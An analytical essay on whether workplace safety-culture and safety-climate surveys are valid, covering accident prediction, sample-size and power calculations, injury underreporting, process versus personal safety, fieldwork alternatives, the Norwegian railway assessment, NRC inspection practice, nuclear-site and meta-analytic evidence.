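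Combining measures from different rows is better than relying on one if their weaknesses differ. Cronbach and Meehl gave several successful predictions more weight when they were about dissimilar things. If survey scores agreed with shutdown counts, inspectors' findings and anonymous reports of near misses, no single mood, reputation or reporting habit would easily explain all three. Agreement with two more questionnaires would add very little, even if the correlations were high.

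## The case that only prediction supports a claim about safety

The US Navy has surveyed the safety climate of its aviation squadrons since 2000, hoping to identify those most likely to have a serious accident, or mishap. In 2010, O'Dea, O'Connor and colleagues were still urging the Navy, in *A Review of the Safety Climate Literature*, to check the scores against mishaps.

People buy safety-culture surveys to learn whether harm is coming, and critics argue that the scores can't be used for this if nobody has ever linked them to harm. Experts might approve every question, members of a squadron might give similar answers, and inspectors might agree with them, yet the lowest-scoring squadrons could still crash no more often than the others. A commander who sent those squadrons for retraining would then have picked the wrong ones and left the dangerous squadrons flying.

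Hogan Assessments, which publishes personality tests for employers, argues that nobody can establish whether a test accurately measures a hidden trait when the trait's existence is in doubt. The company holds that an assessment's job is to predict outcomes outside the test, and that its validity is how well it does so. This view is appealing for safety culture because researchers have more than 51 definitions of it, and a survey that reliably identified the sites about to have accidents would be useful whichever definition was right.

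Cooper and Phillips (2004), in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, reasoned that companies measure safety climate to improve safety, so a survey theme should be called key only if it predicts safety performance. They listed 15 studies in which researchers had not compared survey scores with accidents or any other independent measure of performance. Most had shown only that groups such as older and younger workers answered differently. Cooper and Phillips gave this evidence little weight because survey makers design questionnaires to bring out such differences.

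Without outcome data, nobody can say how low a score has to be before it is worrying. Neither a panel of experts nor a high Cronbach's alpha can supply that threshold. Morrow and colleagues acknowledge that none has been established for a healthy culture.

Prediction can be too easy a test, though. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, pooled earlier studies and found that many surveys included questions on how dangerous the job was. Across sites and work groups, past injuries correlated at −0.47 with answers to those questions and at −0.29 with climate scores overall, although the first figure comes from only 28 groups. Roofers get hurt more often than clerks, and know it, however well their managers treat safety. A survey could therefore meet Hogan's standard by measuring how dangerous the work is. *The relationship between safety climate and injury rates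 across industries*, a 2006 study of 33 companies, also criticises researchers for rarely adjusting for those hazards. A fair test has to compare organisations that do similarly dangerous work, which leaves fewer to compare.

### How many organisations the test needs

Published correlations between survey scores and injuries mostly lie between 0.2 and 0.4, ignoring the minus sign. A researcher who wants to detect a correlation of that size needs enough organisations to distinguish it from luck. By convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 per cent of the time. Power is the probability of getting a significant result when the link is real, and researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. The number of organisations required is about

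*n* = (2.80 / artanh *r*)² + 3.

The 2.80 is the sum of two points on the bell curve, 1.96 for the 5 per cent significance level and 0.84 for 80 per cent power. The function artanh stretches the correlation slightly so that its errors follow the bell curve. For a correlation of 0.2, artanh gives 0.203 and the formula gives 194 organisations. For a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives 85.

| Organisations | Smallest significant correlation | Chance of detecting a true 0.2 | Chance of detecting a true 0.3 |
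|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.81 | 6% | 8% |
| 13 | 0.55 | 10% | 16% |
| 15 | 0.51 | 11% | 19% |
| 63 | 0.25 | 35% | 67% |
| 85 | 0.21 | 45% | 80% |
| 194 | 0.14 | 80% | 99% |

Most real studies belong in the upper rows of the table. An earlier study covered 13 offshore oil and gas installations, too few to detect an effect according to Morrow and colleagues. The British nuclear survey covered 15 organisations, and the American one covered 63 sites. No national nuclear industry could supply 194 sites.

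Small studies can mislead whether or not their results are significant. If the true correlation is 0.3, a study of 15 organisations reaches significance only if it finds a correlation of at least 0.51, which overstates the true value. Cooper and Phillips surveyed a packaging plant twice, a year apart, and compared changes in scores with changes in how safely people worked, as recorded by observers. The correlation was 0.56, which was not significant. A correlation that large is non-significant only when there are a dozen cases or fewer, so the result is not evidence that the two are unrelated.

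The number of organisations needed rises further because a year's accident count mostly reflects luck. If organisations average one accident every ten years, and their true rates have a standard deviation as large as that average, one year's count would correlate with the true rates at only about 0.30. Even a survey that measured danger perfectly would correlate with the count no more strongly than that. If a survey is as reliable as the American nuclear one (0.73), and the culture it measures correlates at 0.5 with the true accident rate, its expected correlation with one year's accidents is about 0.13. Detecting a correlation that small takes around 470 organisations.

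Collecting accidents for ten years instead of one would raise the ceiling from 0.30 to 0.71. But over ten years managers and staff change, and the survey goes out of date. Beus and colleagues found that scores predicted injuries less well the longer researchers counted them, and the length of the count accounted for 39 per cent of the variation among 11 results. Bergman and colleagues, in *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment*, ask how long a company can rely on a survey before it needs a new one. Where accidents are rare, a survey may go out of date before enough of them have happened to test it.

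Testing whether a survey predicts accidents is feasible where accidents are common. *Is perception of safety climate a relevant predictor for occupational accidents* (2018) compared 3,864 Danish manual workers' survey answers from 2012 with the accidents they reported in 2014. Such a test is more practical for surveys used at building sites than for those used at nuclear reactors, where accidents are rare.

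### What a clean record shows

A few years without accidents are weak evidence that an organisation is safe. Suppose 30 companies go one year without a major accident, or six companies go five years, so that either record covers 30 organisation-years. If each company has the same yearly risk *p* and accidents happen independently, the chance of that record is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.095. By the rule of three, a statistical approximation, the yearly risk after *n* clean years could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, or about 10 per cent after 30 years. A company running that risk would have about a 65 per cent chance of an accident within ten years.

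The record is even weaker evidence about the survey. If half of the 30 years belong to high-scoring companies and half to low-scoring ones, the upper limit on annual risk is nearly 20 per cent for each half, so the low scorers could be close to that limit while the high scorers have almost no risk, or the other way round. Ruling out an annual risk above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 clean years, which the 63 American nuclear sites would need 48 years to accumulate.

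As flying has become safer, the Navy has had fewer accidents against which to validate a survey. Accidents destroyed 776 of its aircraft in 1954 and 24 in 2000. O'Dea and colleagues conclude that mishap rates are no longer a useful measure of safety performance.

### Injuries that never reach the record

Even where accidents are common, the records may be a poor standard. Washington State University's *Accident under reporting and safety climate* explains that an injury reaches official statistics only if the worker tells the employer and the employer tells the regulator.

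Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti measured losses at the second stage among 37 companies building a large semiconductor factory. They compared the injury logs that federal law requires with the injuries reported to the project's insurance programme, according to *Construction Workers' Reasons for Not Reporting Work-Related Injuries* (Moore, Cigularov and colleagues, 2013). *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms* reports that companies with a poor safety climate had left 81 per cent of eligible injuries out of their logs, compared with 47 per cent for companies with a good one.

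Suppose two companies each have 100 eligible injuries, and the one with the poor safety climate logs 19 while the one with the good climate logs 53. At the same reporting rate, the first company could have 250 injuries and still appear safer, because it would log only 47 or 48. A researcher who compared a perfectly accurate survey with these logs might conclude that good safety climates cause injuries.

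*Validating The Safety Measurement Culture Survey* (Young, 2021), an undergraduate thesis, tests a questionnaire on how companies collect and use safety data. Companies with higher scores had more recorded incidents, perhaps because they reported incidents more fully. If so, the result could well count in the survey's favor.

Workers also hide injuries at the first stage. Moore and colleagues surveyed 135 American plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters, of whom 36 had failed to report an injury. Most of the 36 said that the injury was small, but nine feared that contractors would not hire them again, and five wanted a bonus for losing no work time. Probst and Graso's *Pressure to produce = pressure to reduce accident reporting?* (2013) found that employees who felt under heavy production pressure had more accidents and reported fewer of them. A safety-culture survey should detect production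 pressure, but that pressure also distorts the accident data used to check the survey.

Researchers could count only injuries that are hard to hide, but those are rarer. Beus and colleagues could use 11 studies to test whether a group's climate predicted its later injuries. Only two of them, covering 50 groups in total, were limited to injuries that needed more than first aid.

### Accidents that change the answers

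An accident can lower the scores in the next survey. Many researchers have nevertheless surveyed staff, counted the accidents of the previous year or two, and presented the correlation as evidence that a poor safety climate causes accidents.

Beus and colleagues separated studies that counted injuries before the survey from those that counted them after. A group's climate score correlated at −0.29 with past injuries and at −0.24 with later ones. The difference is small, and they took the two figures as a sign that climate and injuries influence each other.

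A less favourable reading is that the scores mostly reflect past injuries, which help to predict later ones because dangerous sites tend to stay dangerous. If sites' injury records in one period correlated at 0.8 with their records in the next, scores that only reflected past injuries would correlate with later ones at −0.29 × 0.8, or −0.23, which is nearly all of the −0.24. The 0.8 is an assumption, but the calculation shows why surveying staff first and counting accidents afterwards is not quite enough. To show that a survey gives its buyers a warning they didn't already have, researchers need to test whether it predicts accidents better than the site's own record does.

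### Back strains and explosions

The injuries in most company records may also be the wrong kind of harm. In *Thinking about process safety indicators* (2009), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins distinguishes personal safety, which concerns falls, trips and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which concerns escapes of toxic or flammable material that can kill many people at once. Most injuries come from personal safety hazards, so injury rates mainly show how well a company manages those. Hopkins points to Esso's gas plant at Longford, Australia, which had an impeccable injury rate before it exploded, although it was managing its major hazards badly. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (2008) repeats his point that airlines try to prevent back strains among baggage handlers, but none of them thinks this makes flying safer.

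BP made the equivalent mistake at its Texas City refinery, where explosions on 23 March 2005 killed 15 workers and injured 180 (Energy Institute, *Occupational safety vs process safety*, 2011). An independent panel found that relying on injury rates had significantly hindered BP's view of process risk (AIChE, 2014). The US Chemical Safety Board stressed the same distinction to offshore operators at a 2012 hearing on the Deepwater Horizon explosion (Occupational Health & Safety, *CSB Renews Push for Process Safety Focus*, 2012).

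The American nuclear survey fits this distinction. Workplace injuries were the only one of the eleven outcomes that did not correlate significantly with overall scores in either the year of the survey or the next. The correlations were 0.01 and −0.25, the second just short of significance. Someone who checked the survey only against injuries might have rejected it, even though sites with higher scores had fewer unplanned reactor shutdowns. Even if a survey predicted injuries well, that would be weak evidence about the risk of a meltdown.

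*Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) compared survey answers with the right kind of outcome, process incidents. At 62 sites of one manufacturer, 7,728 employees answered 12 questions on process safety, and the paper compared their answers with each site's incidents in the year before and the year after. Staff at sites with more fires and spills tended to rate their site's housekeeping lower. For moderately serious spills and releases, the correlation was −0.28 with incidents before the survey and −0.42 with incidents after it. A buyer would hope for the stronger correlation to be with later incidents, as it was here.

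Payne and colleagues' evidence is weaker than it first appears, though. They calculated 96 correlations for spills and releases alone, and seven were significant. Chance would produce about five, with two or three in the expected direction. All seven were in the expected direction, so the result is probably not due to chance alone. Sites averaged 7.1 environmental near misses in the year before the survey, with a standard deviation of 36.7, which is possible only if a single site recorded more than two fifths of the total. That site may have been the most dangerous of the 62, or the one where staff reported most honestly. The worst incidents, such as those causing more than $150,000 of property damage, are the ones a company most wants a survey to predict, but Payne and colleagues had to leave them out because there were too few to analyse.

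### When nobody can wait for accidents

One reply is that the critics' standard rules out measurement where harm would be worst. Warehouses could have enough accidents to test a survey within a few years, but reactors might never have enough. A new and dangerous industry would need several disasters before anyone could justify surveying its staff about safety.

Hopkins would soften the demand for prediction as nuclear regulators already do, by counting smaller events that happen often enough to give a meaningful rate. The Texas City refinery had numerous fires and several hundred escapes of material in the year before its 2005 explosion. For airlines, O'Connor, O'Dea and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring safety climate in aviation*, accept that accidents are too rare to use and propose using the safety data that companies already collect through reporting and flight-monitoring programmes.

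A gas leak is a better outcome to predict than a back strain, because a leak is one of the steps towards an explosion. Predicting leaks lets researchers partly meet the critics' standard in industries with few disasters. But it works only for steps that somebody has already recognised and agreed to count. Before the Longford explosion the plant had an unusual cold-temperature incident, which Hopkins thinks the company should have treated as a warning. A one-off event like that would not have appeared in any incident rate.

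The critics can also answer that they accept surveys for other purposes. Cooper and Phillips insisted on prediction but still recommended surveys for finding out how employees see the way their company handles safety. An untested survey cannot support an inference from those views to the chance of a disaster. If the test is difficult to run, that is a reason to hedge the inference, just as an engineer who cannot load-test a bridge sets a lower weight limit. The difficulty does not make the score more accurate.

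## The case that questionnaires cannot capture culture

Researchers who see culture as a group's way of life argue that much of it consists of things people do without thinking and never put into words, so a questionnaire collects opinions about the organisation instead. Even a survey that reliably predicted accidents would not satisfy them, though it would satisfy the critics who demand prediction, whether or not anybody could say what it measured. On this view, the scores might still be useful, but it would be wrong to call them a measure of safety culture.

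### Three layers of culture

The argument relies largely on Edgar Schein's model of culture, which Guldenmund applies to safety. The model's three layers are artefacts, espoused values and basic assumptions. Artefacts are the visible surface, which in a workplace includes warning signs, the minutes of meetings, and whether people wear their goggles. Espoused values are the reasons people give when a visitor asks about the artefacts. A manager might say that everyone wears goggles because safety comes first. Schein warns that espoused values are a good guide to what people will say, but not always to what they will do. Basic assumptions are the hidden core, and they never come up in such conversations.

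One of Guldenmund's examples of an assumption is that workers need constant supervision. A company that assumes this will probably employ many supervisors and put them close to the work. If a visitor asked why, a manager might talk about support and coaching.

People cannot report an assumption they have never noticed. A manager who has only worked in companies that supervise workers constantly thinks of this as the normal way to run a factory, not as a belief. Guldenmund argues that members discover their own assumptions through contrast, for example when they move to a company that leaves its workers alone. Attempts to change an organisation can also reveal assumptions, because people resist when a change threatens one.

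A researcher who suspected that employees shared an assumption could turn it into a survey item, such as "Workers here need constant supervision". But if everyone in the company did share it, they would all give the same answer. The item could not then correlate with anything, and the survey maker would probably delete it after the factor analysis. Guldenmund describes a conflict between statistics, which depends on differences between people, and culture, which is what they have in common. Surveying several companies eases the problem, because an assumption may be universal in one and absent in another, but the researcher still has to guess the right question beforehand.

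Guldenmund and two colleagues looked for the core of the culture at a Dutch dairy factory. Staff claimed that production disturbances had nothing to do with safety, although 72 per cent of accidents were related to them. According to the factory's manuals, it supervised all contractors' work, but researchers who watched and photographed the installation of a large new machine saw no such supervision. The researchers hypothesized that workers assumed they were true professionals, who therefore knew what was safe, and that every man should stick to his trade. People who think like this have little reason to report incidents or correct a colleague, and the workers avoided both. They could also have sincerely agreed with a survey statement that the factory did everything it could about safety.

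### What the answers record

In a 2007 review, Guldenmund found that questionnaire research had not come near the core of culture. Studies produced very different factors, and most failed to reproduce the factors of an earlier study, even in the same type of company. If the factors were dimensions of culture, they should have recurred. Some newer surveys have done better. The factor structure of the British nuclear inventory, for instance, fitted a second sample of workers, though less well than the first.

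A factor about management did recur. It appeared in about three quarters of the studies and often accounted for most of the variation. Guldenmund thinks it reflects how workers feel about their managers. Most workers rarely meet senior managers and know little about their decisions, so they answer from general trust or distrust. He accepts that the answers are better informed where managers regularly visit the shop floor.

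Hopkins (2018), in *The use and abuse of culture*, objects to treating culture as something that individuals carry around with them, since the same worker may be cautious at the plant but try to go as close to the edge as possible at a hang-gliding club. He prefers to define culture as "the way we do things around here", and he looks for it in how people react when somebody breaks a rule. When he walked down a company's staircase with a bag in each hand, a manager offered to carry one so that he could hold the handrail. At his university, signs order cyclists to dismount in pedestrian areas, but they never do and nothing happens to them. By this definition, holding the handrail is part of the company's culture and dismounting is not part of the university's, whatever the average attitude to stairs or bicycles. Stian Antonsen, a Norwegian safety researcher, has similar doubts about surveys,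 partly because one gave favourable results on the Snorre A oil platform before a gas blowout there.

An average can hide a split among the staff, and Guldenmund points out that opposed groups can also disturb the factor analysis. Suppose a company has equal numbers of operators and engineers. Within each group, answers to two statements correlate at 0.60 and have a standard deviation of 1. If operators average 1.5 points higher on the first statement and engineers 1.5 points higher on the second, the correlation across the company is about 0.02. The survey maker might drop both statements as unrelated, although they reveal an important split in the company. If operators instead averaged 1.5 points higher on both statements, the correlation would rise to 0.74. Analysing the groups separately solves the problem if the survey maker knows which groups to separate.

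Schein treats behaviour as an outward sign that may or may not reflect a culture's underlying assumptions, while Hopkins holds that an organisation's practices are its culture. Workers cannot report assumptions they have never noticed, but they can report what happened the last time somebody stopped a job. Hopkins's definition therefore leaves room for questionnaires about specific practices, if people answer them honestly.

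### Working without a questionnaire

In *Studying organisational cultures and their effects on safety*, Hopkins names two alternatives to surveys. Researchers can immerse themselves in an organisation or read the evidence that inquiries collect after major accidents. Inquiries collect a lot of detail, but only about organisations that have already had a major accident. Readers who know about the accident may also see signs of a bad culture in things that looked ordinary at the time.

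Researchers who study organisations from the inside usually observe people, talk to them and read documents. One spent a total of ten weeks aboard five lobster boats and compared what the crews did with how they rated themselves. Another team went through several years of team-meeting minutes and counted the word "safety". Guldenmund and a colleague studied two service departments of a Dutch steel company and sorted the measures taken after accidents by whether they dealt with the hazard, put a barrier in its way or protected the person at risk. The records supported their finding that the departments tended to blame victims instead of solving the underlying problem.

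The steelworkers also answered a questionnaire and gave their highest marks to communication about safety. Interviews showed that they meant these marks as a complaint, not praise, because they thought there was too much talk about safety and were fed up with it.

The researcher uses such material to propose an assumption, works out a situation in which it should be visible, and goes back to look. The researcher then keeps, changes or rejects the assumption, and stops when more data add nothing new.

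### The Norwegian railway in 2010 and 2011

Norway's rail regulator authorised the National Rail Administration, which manages the country's railway infrastructure, on condition that it improved its safety management and culture. The administration hired the consultancy DNV to assess its culture twice. *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2012) describes the work from DNV's side. The consultants gave one questionnaire to managers and another to the workforce, with response rates of 74 per cent in 2010 and nearly 80 per cent in 2011. They also held more than 200 interviews of about 70 minutes each.

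In 2010, employees gave the administration quite high marks for reporting. In the interviews, they explained that they reported technical faults and incidents involving outside organisations, but not their own or their colleagues' mistakes. They feared the consequences and thought it wrong to report a colleague. Their questionnaire answers may still have been honest, since somebody who reports every broken signal can fairly agree that people report problems.

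Managers gave much higher marks to statements that contained the word "safety" than to statements about safety management that did not. When DNV asked why, they typically said the word triggered a reflex to give a good score. When DNV asked what would cause the next big rail accident, one interviewee thought it "must be something induced by nature". DNV concluded that the organisation regarded safety as something it already had, thanks to its rules and barriers. As the consultants were finishing their interviews, empty freight wagons rolled out of control from a yard in Oslo to the harbour and killed three people. The accident fits DNV's conclusion, but it may also have influenced it.

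The scores rose on nearly every dimension in 2011, but most interviewees struggled to name any change in their daily work that could explain the rise, and they described the same reluctance to report mistakes. A buyer with only the questionnaire would probably have announced a success. Incident reports had increased dramatically, which DNV attributed mainly to feeding several sources of information into one database. The scores had also risen about equally on all factors, although much of the administration's effort had gone into learning from incidents. DNV concluded that staff had noticed the extra attention from management, and that the culture had not changed.

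The evidence about reporting is strong because interviewees described specific things they did not do. The conclusion that the culture had not changed is less secure. DNV had assumed from the start that the time between the assessments, little more than a year, was too short for cultural change. Hopkins dismisses as nonsense the common claim that changing a large organisation's culture takes five to seven years. He describes a contract under which Shell required a Korean shipyard to sack the senior manager of any area where somebody died. Behaviour in the yard changed immediately after the first dismissal. DNV also heard of a change in practice. After a controller nearly cleared two trains to meet head-on on a single track, the response was to examine the scattered procedures and the design of the control room. Previously, the controller would simply have been blamed. Hopkins might well call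 this the beginning of a cultural change.

Rolfsen concludes that nobody should assess safety culture by questionnaire alone. DNV sells safety-culture assessments, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its interviews did correct a serious error. The questionnaire also contributed, because its scores differed between statements with and without the word "safety".

### How American inspectors combine methods

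The NRC's April 2025 guidance leaves surveys out of its assessments of safety culture at nuclear plants whose performance has prompted a special inspection. Inspectors interview people, observe work, read records and trace selected events in detail. They must examine each trait of a good safety culture by at least two methods, and at least two assessors must collect the information independently. The NRC considers a finding valid if different methods produce it and reliable if different assessors reach it.

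Inspectors interview about 20 per cent of the workers and supervisors in the groups closest to the plant's problems, and about 10 per cent in other major groups. If observation is their main method for assessing a trait, they watch at least 25 activities during a one-week inspection. Their checklists include whether anyone admitted an error and how colleagues reacted. They do not count what a single interviewee says unless another source supports it. They ignore evidence of low morale unless it contributes significantly to weaknesses in safety culture, which helps them avoid mistaking goodwill towards the employer for safety culture.

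Agreement between methods is harder to achieve than a high Cronbach's alpha. Employees who like their managers may answer every question more favorably, but they cannot easily alter the minutes of a budget meeting. Still, two assessors who use the same list of traits may overlook the same things, and both know beforehand that the plant is in trouble. The NRC tells observers to watch several activities together first and settle any differences over the checklist. If inspectors also published how often they agreed before that discussion, readers could judge how reliable the observations were.

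### In defence of surveys

Surveys can reach everyone. Suppose three people in a department of 30 have hidden a mistake because they feared punishment. Interviews with a randomly chosen tenth of the department would miss all three about 72 per cent of the time. A survey with the Norwegian response rate of 74 per cent would miss all three only about 2 per cent of the time, if people with something to hide were as likely to respond as anyone else.

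Surveys can also be anonymous, which face-to-face interviews never fully are. The NRC advises against focus groups on sensitive subjects or where participants worry about confidentiality. In Norway, however, employees told interviewers things that their anonymous answers had not shown. The survey items may be partly at fault, since a direct question about whether people report their colleagues' mistakes might have revealed the problem without interviews.

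Questionnaires also let researchers put the same questions to different departments, or to one department in different years. Guldenmund accepts questionnaires for this purpose and acknowledges that nobody has a validated instrument for showing whether basic assumptions have improved.

Surveys can be useful without reaching the core of a culture. If most workers in a unit believe that their supervisor would punish them for stopping a job, the company needs to know, whether that belief is a basic assumption or only a current opinion. Much of the anthropological objection does not apply to surveys presented as measures of safety climate rather than safety culture.

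The critics' own methods have a reliability problem, which they seldom measure. Guldenmund asks whether another researcher would find the same assumptions in the same company, and notes that Schein does not address the question explicitly. Sending two teams to one company separately and comparing their accounts would test this. Schein's model is also hard to refute, as Guldenmund recognises, because it can accommodate both agreement and conflict between what people say and what they assume. A researcher can dismiss a good score as an automatic answer and accept a bad one as evidence of what employees really assume. DNV at least gave a reason that its results could have contradicted, since a larger rise on the learning factors would have counted in favour of real change.

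Fieldwork does not solve the problem of missing accident data either. Guldenmund studied a Dutch company whose 484 employees inspected things such as pipes and welds, often alone and at unfamiliar sites. He held interviews and group sessions and received 187 completed questionnaires, in which workers rated themselves as fairly careful. On a five-level scale of cultural maturity, eight managers gave the company an average of 3.30, while two groups of workers gave it 2.23 and 2.34. Guldenmund judged it "reactive", meaning it acted on safety mainly after something had gone wrong. Yet the company had no record of a severe injury or death in almost 70 years. He credited its responsible workforce, conceded that the record might have been luck, and doubted that the culture could be called inadequate. Using several methods gave him a fuller picture of the company, but no way to tell how dangerous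 it was.

### Where the two sides agree

Leading researchers on both sides now recommend more than one method. *Surfacing your safety culture* presents a model by Cooper, who insisted on prediction in his work with Phillips. The model measures safety culture through climate surveys, audits of the safety management system and observation of behaviour. Guldenmund treats survey answers as material to interpret alongside interviews and records.

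Glendon and Stanton, in *Perspectives on Safety Culture*, give a reason to combine surveys with fieldwork. They contrast the view that managers shape culture from above with a view that starts from below and allows for subcultures, and find that most organisations show elements of both. A survey can show how far managers' priorities have spread, while fieldwork is better for finding out what a particular crew does with them.

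The two sides also largely agree on how to divide the work between surveys and interviews. The NRC does not run its own surveys in these assessments, but its inspectors review the plant's latest outside assessment to decide which groups need closer attention. They also check whether the operator followed up any survey with interviews. The British regulator's guide advises organisations to hold interviews and focus groups on the topics where they score lowest.

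However, an interviewer who followed up only the low scores at the Norwegian railway would not have asked about reporting, which scored well. Interviewers should check some of the high scores too, especially on topics where staff know which answer their managers want.

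## Do surveys that pass these tests predict safety?

Researchers have used many safety surveys in workplaces where accidents are common. If surveys with expert approval and good internal statistics usually predict harm there, passing the same tests is some evidence that a new survey at a reactor will too. But this holds only if surveys that fail the tests predict harm less well. Otherwise, a survey maker could assume as much about any safety survey. There is a lot of evidence that the usual surveys predict harm weakly, but little on whether those that pass the tests predict it better.

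### What the pooled studies found

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, usually giving larger studies more weight. Sharon Clarke published one on safety climate and accidents in 2006. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) pooled 90 studies of what makes people work safely, many of them on climate. Beus and colleagues (2010) used a narrower set, excluding studies that did not make clear whether the injuries came before or after the survey.

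| Meta-analysis | Correlation between climate and | Samples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke | accidents before the survey | 25 | −0.22 |
| Clarke | accidents after the survey | 6 | −0.35 |
| Christian and colleagues | a group's accidents, mostly from studies done at one time | 13 | −0.39 |
| Christian and colleagues | an individual's accidents, mostly from studies done at one time | 27 | −0.14 |
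| Beus and colleagues | a group's injuries before the survey | 10 | −0.29 |
| Beus and colleagues | a group's injuries after the survey | 11 | −0.24 |
| Beus and colleagues | an individual's injuries before the survey | 32 | −0.16 |

Morrow and colleagues cite Clarke's figures. Beus and colleagues give −0.33 instead of −0.35 for later accidents, and point out that Clarke mixed studies of individuals with studies of groups.

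All the averages have the expected sign. The −0.24 is the most useful to a buyer because the injuries happened after the survey. It is also less likely to be inflated than the −0.39. Christian and colleagues searched only for articles in peer-reviewed journals, which are more likely to publish striking results, while Beus and colleagues also asked researchers for unpublished work.

These averages estimate what the correlation would be if the surveys had no random error. Before this correction, the −0.24 was −0.22. At −0.22, if scores and injury rates both followed a bell curve, a group with a below-average score would have an above-average injury rate about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

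The link between survey scores and accidents does not seem to come from people's moods, which would make it strongest when the same workers answered the survey and reported the accidents. Christian and colleagues found that it was weaker in that case. For groups, the average correlation was −0.42 across 11 samples with medical or official injury records and −0.21 across two samples that relied on workers' own reports. For individuals, it was −0.20 with records and −0.13 with workers' own reports.

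Mood is a bigger worry in the results on safe behaviour, such as following rules and volunteering for safety work, because workers described their own behaviour in 30 of the 31 samples of individuals. Climate correlated with safe behaviour at 0.49 for individuals and 0.51 for groups. Morrow and colleagues quote a range of 0.43 to 0.61 for such correlations, but the 0.61 is the figure for workers' safety knowledge from Christian and colleagues, whose figures for overall climate run from 0.40 to 0.59. The average was higher, at 0.69, in the three samples where outside observers or records provided the data on behaviour, but those samples covered only 93 groups.

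An average can also hide large differences between workplaces. Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation with later injuries lies between −0.65 and +0.18 in 95 per cent of settings. If the correlations follow a bell curve, about one setting in eight has no link or a link in the wrong direction. Christian and colleagues found much less variation between their samples of groups, so it is unclear how much a buyer should worry about this.

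The most dependable theme was management's commitment to safety. Its average correlation with later injuries was −0.30, and the estimated range, −0.41 to −0.18, did not include zero. Guldenmund suspects that this theme mostly measures how workers feel about their managers. If he is right, those feelings give some warning of injuries, which would be useful to a buyer whatever the theme is called. Higher scores on safety procedures and safety communication were associated with more injuries, with an average correlation of +0.19 for each theme, although each average came from only four small samples.

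### The American nuclear sites

The injuries in the pooled studies are mostly everyday ones. The survey of staff at 63 American nuclear sites in June to August 2010 is closer to the case of an industry without accidents, because Morrow and colleagues compared its scores mainly with signs of how well each plant was running. The table shows how sites' overall scores correlated with eleven outcomes, with asterisks marking statistically significant results.

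| Outcome | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety complaints from site staff to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings that inspectors linked to culture | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Findings of this kind about how people worked | −0.28* | −0.12 |
| Findings of this kind about how the site fixed problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Repeated findings that became a formal concern | −0.23 | −0.26* |
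| Level of regulatory oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Impurities in plant water | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Human errors that led to events | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Workplace injuries | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Sites with better scores generally did better on these measures. Six of the eleven correlations were significant in the year of the survey and seven in the following year. For the overall score, the average correlation was about the same in both years (−0.26 and −0.27), although Morrow and colleagues thought that the links with same-year outcomes tended to be stronger. This is encouraging for using the survey as an early warning.

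Morrow and colleagues calculated 220 correlations by comparing the overall score and each of the survey's nine themes with every outcome in both years. They marked 97 as significant, all in the expected direction, where chance alone would produce about 11. But the themes overlap heavily, so a chance correlation with one tends to appear with others too. Under a stricter test that uses only the overall score and corrects for its 22 correlations, a correlation would have to reach about −0.38. Only the correlations with inspection findings in 2010 and water impurities in 2011 do. The general pattern is therefore more convincing than most of the individual results.

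Individual results can also change quickly. In 2010, training quality had the strongest correlation with shutdowns of any theme, at −0.46, but in 2011 its correlation was −0.09. A company that looked only at 2010 might have concluded that training was the best way to prevent shutdowns.

The eleven outcomes overlap too. Five depend wholly or partly on inspection findings, and inspectors decide which findings to link to culture. Shutdowns, water impurities, errors and lost output depend least on inspectors' opinions. Survey scores correlated with each of these four in at least one of the two years, and with shutdowns and water impurities in both.

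In 2010, one site had 66 complaints to the regulator, when the average was 6, and it accounts for about four-fifths of that year's variation in complaints between sites. The correlation of −0.41 between complaints and questioning attitude, the theme Morrow and colleagues singled out, must therefore depend heavily on how that site's staff answered the survey. The link still looks real, because the correlation was −0.48 in 2011, when no site had more than 16 complaints.

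Morrow and colleagues also used all nine themes together to predict each outcome. They reported that the themes explained 23 to 52 per cent of the variation in most of the 2010 measures. With only 63 sites, nine columns of random numbers would explain about 15 per cent, and adjusting for this lowers the range to 10 to 43 per cent. After the same adjustment, the themes explained none of the variation in the following year's inspection findings.

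The study did not test whether the scores predicted safety in 2011 better than the plants' own 2010 records did. Staff answered the survey about halfway through 2010, having seen that part of the year for themselves, so a regulator might have learned little from their scores that the records did not show.

A regulator would value an earlier warning. *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review* (McKenna, 2023) covers 15 years of the NRC's oversight of safety culture. Inspectors were very good at explaining what had gone wrong at plants whose performance had already declined badly, but less successful at getting operators to act before a decline. In 2004, six years before this survey, the NRC's commissioners had ruled out surveying plant staff and told inspectors to rely on their own observations.

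The survey would have been an imprecise substitute. If the NRC had visited the fifth of sites with the lowest scores, about 32 per cent of them would have been among the fifth with the most shutdowns in the following year, given a correlation of −0.27 and assuming bell curves for both quantities. Choosing sites at random would have found 20 per cent. That improvement is worthwhile if a visit is cheap, but about two out of three visits would still have gone to sites outside the fifth with the most shutdowns.

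### Hospitals

Few hospital safety-culture surveys have been tested against harm to patients. Alsalem, Bowie and Morrison (2018), in *Assessing safety climate in acute hospital settings*, searched for English-language questionnaires from 2004 to 2014 that any hospital could give its staff, and found five. Developers reported evidence of content validity and factor analysis results for all five, and most of the scales had an alpha of at least 0.70. They reported a test against independent outcomes for only one, a nine-item questionnaire for nurses called the Safety Organizing Scale. Nursing units with higher scores had fewer reported medication errors and fewer patient falls.

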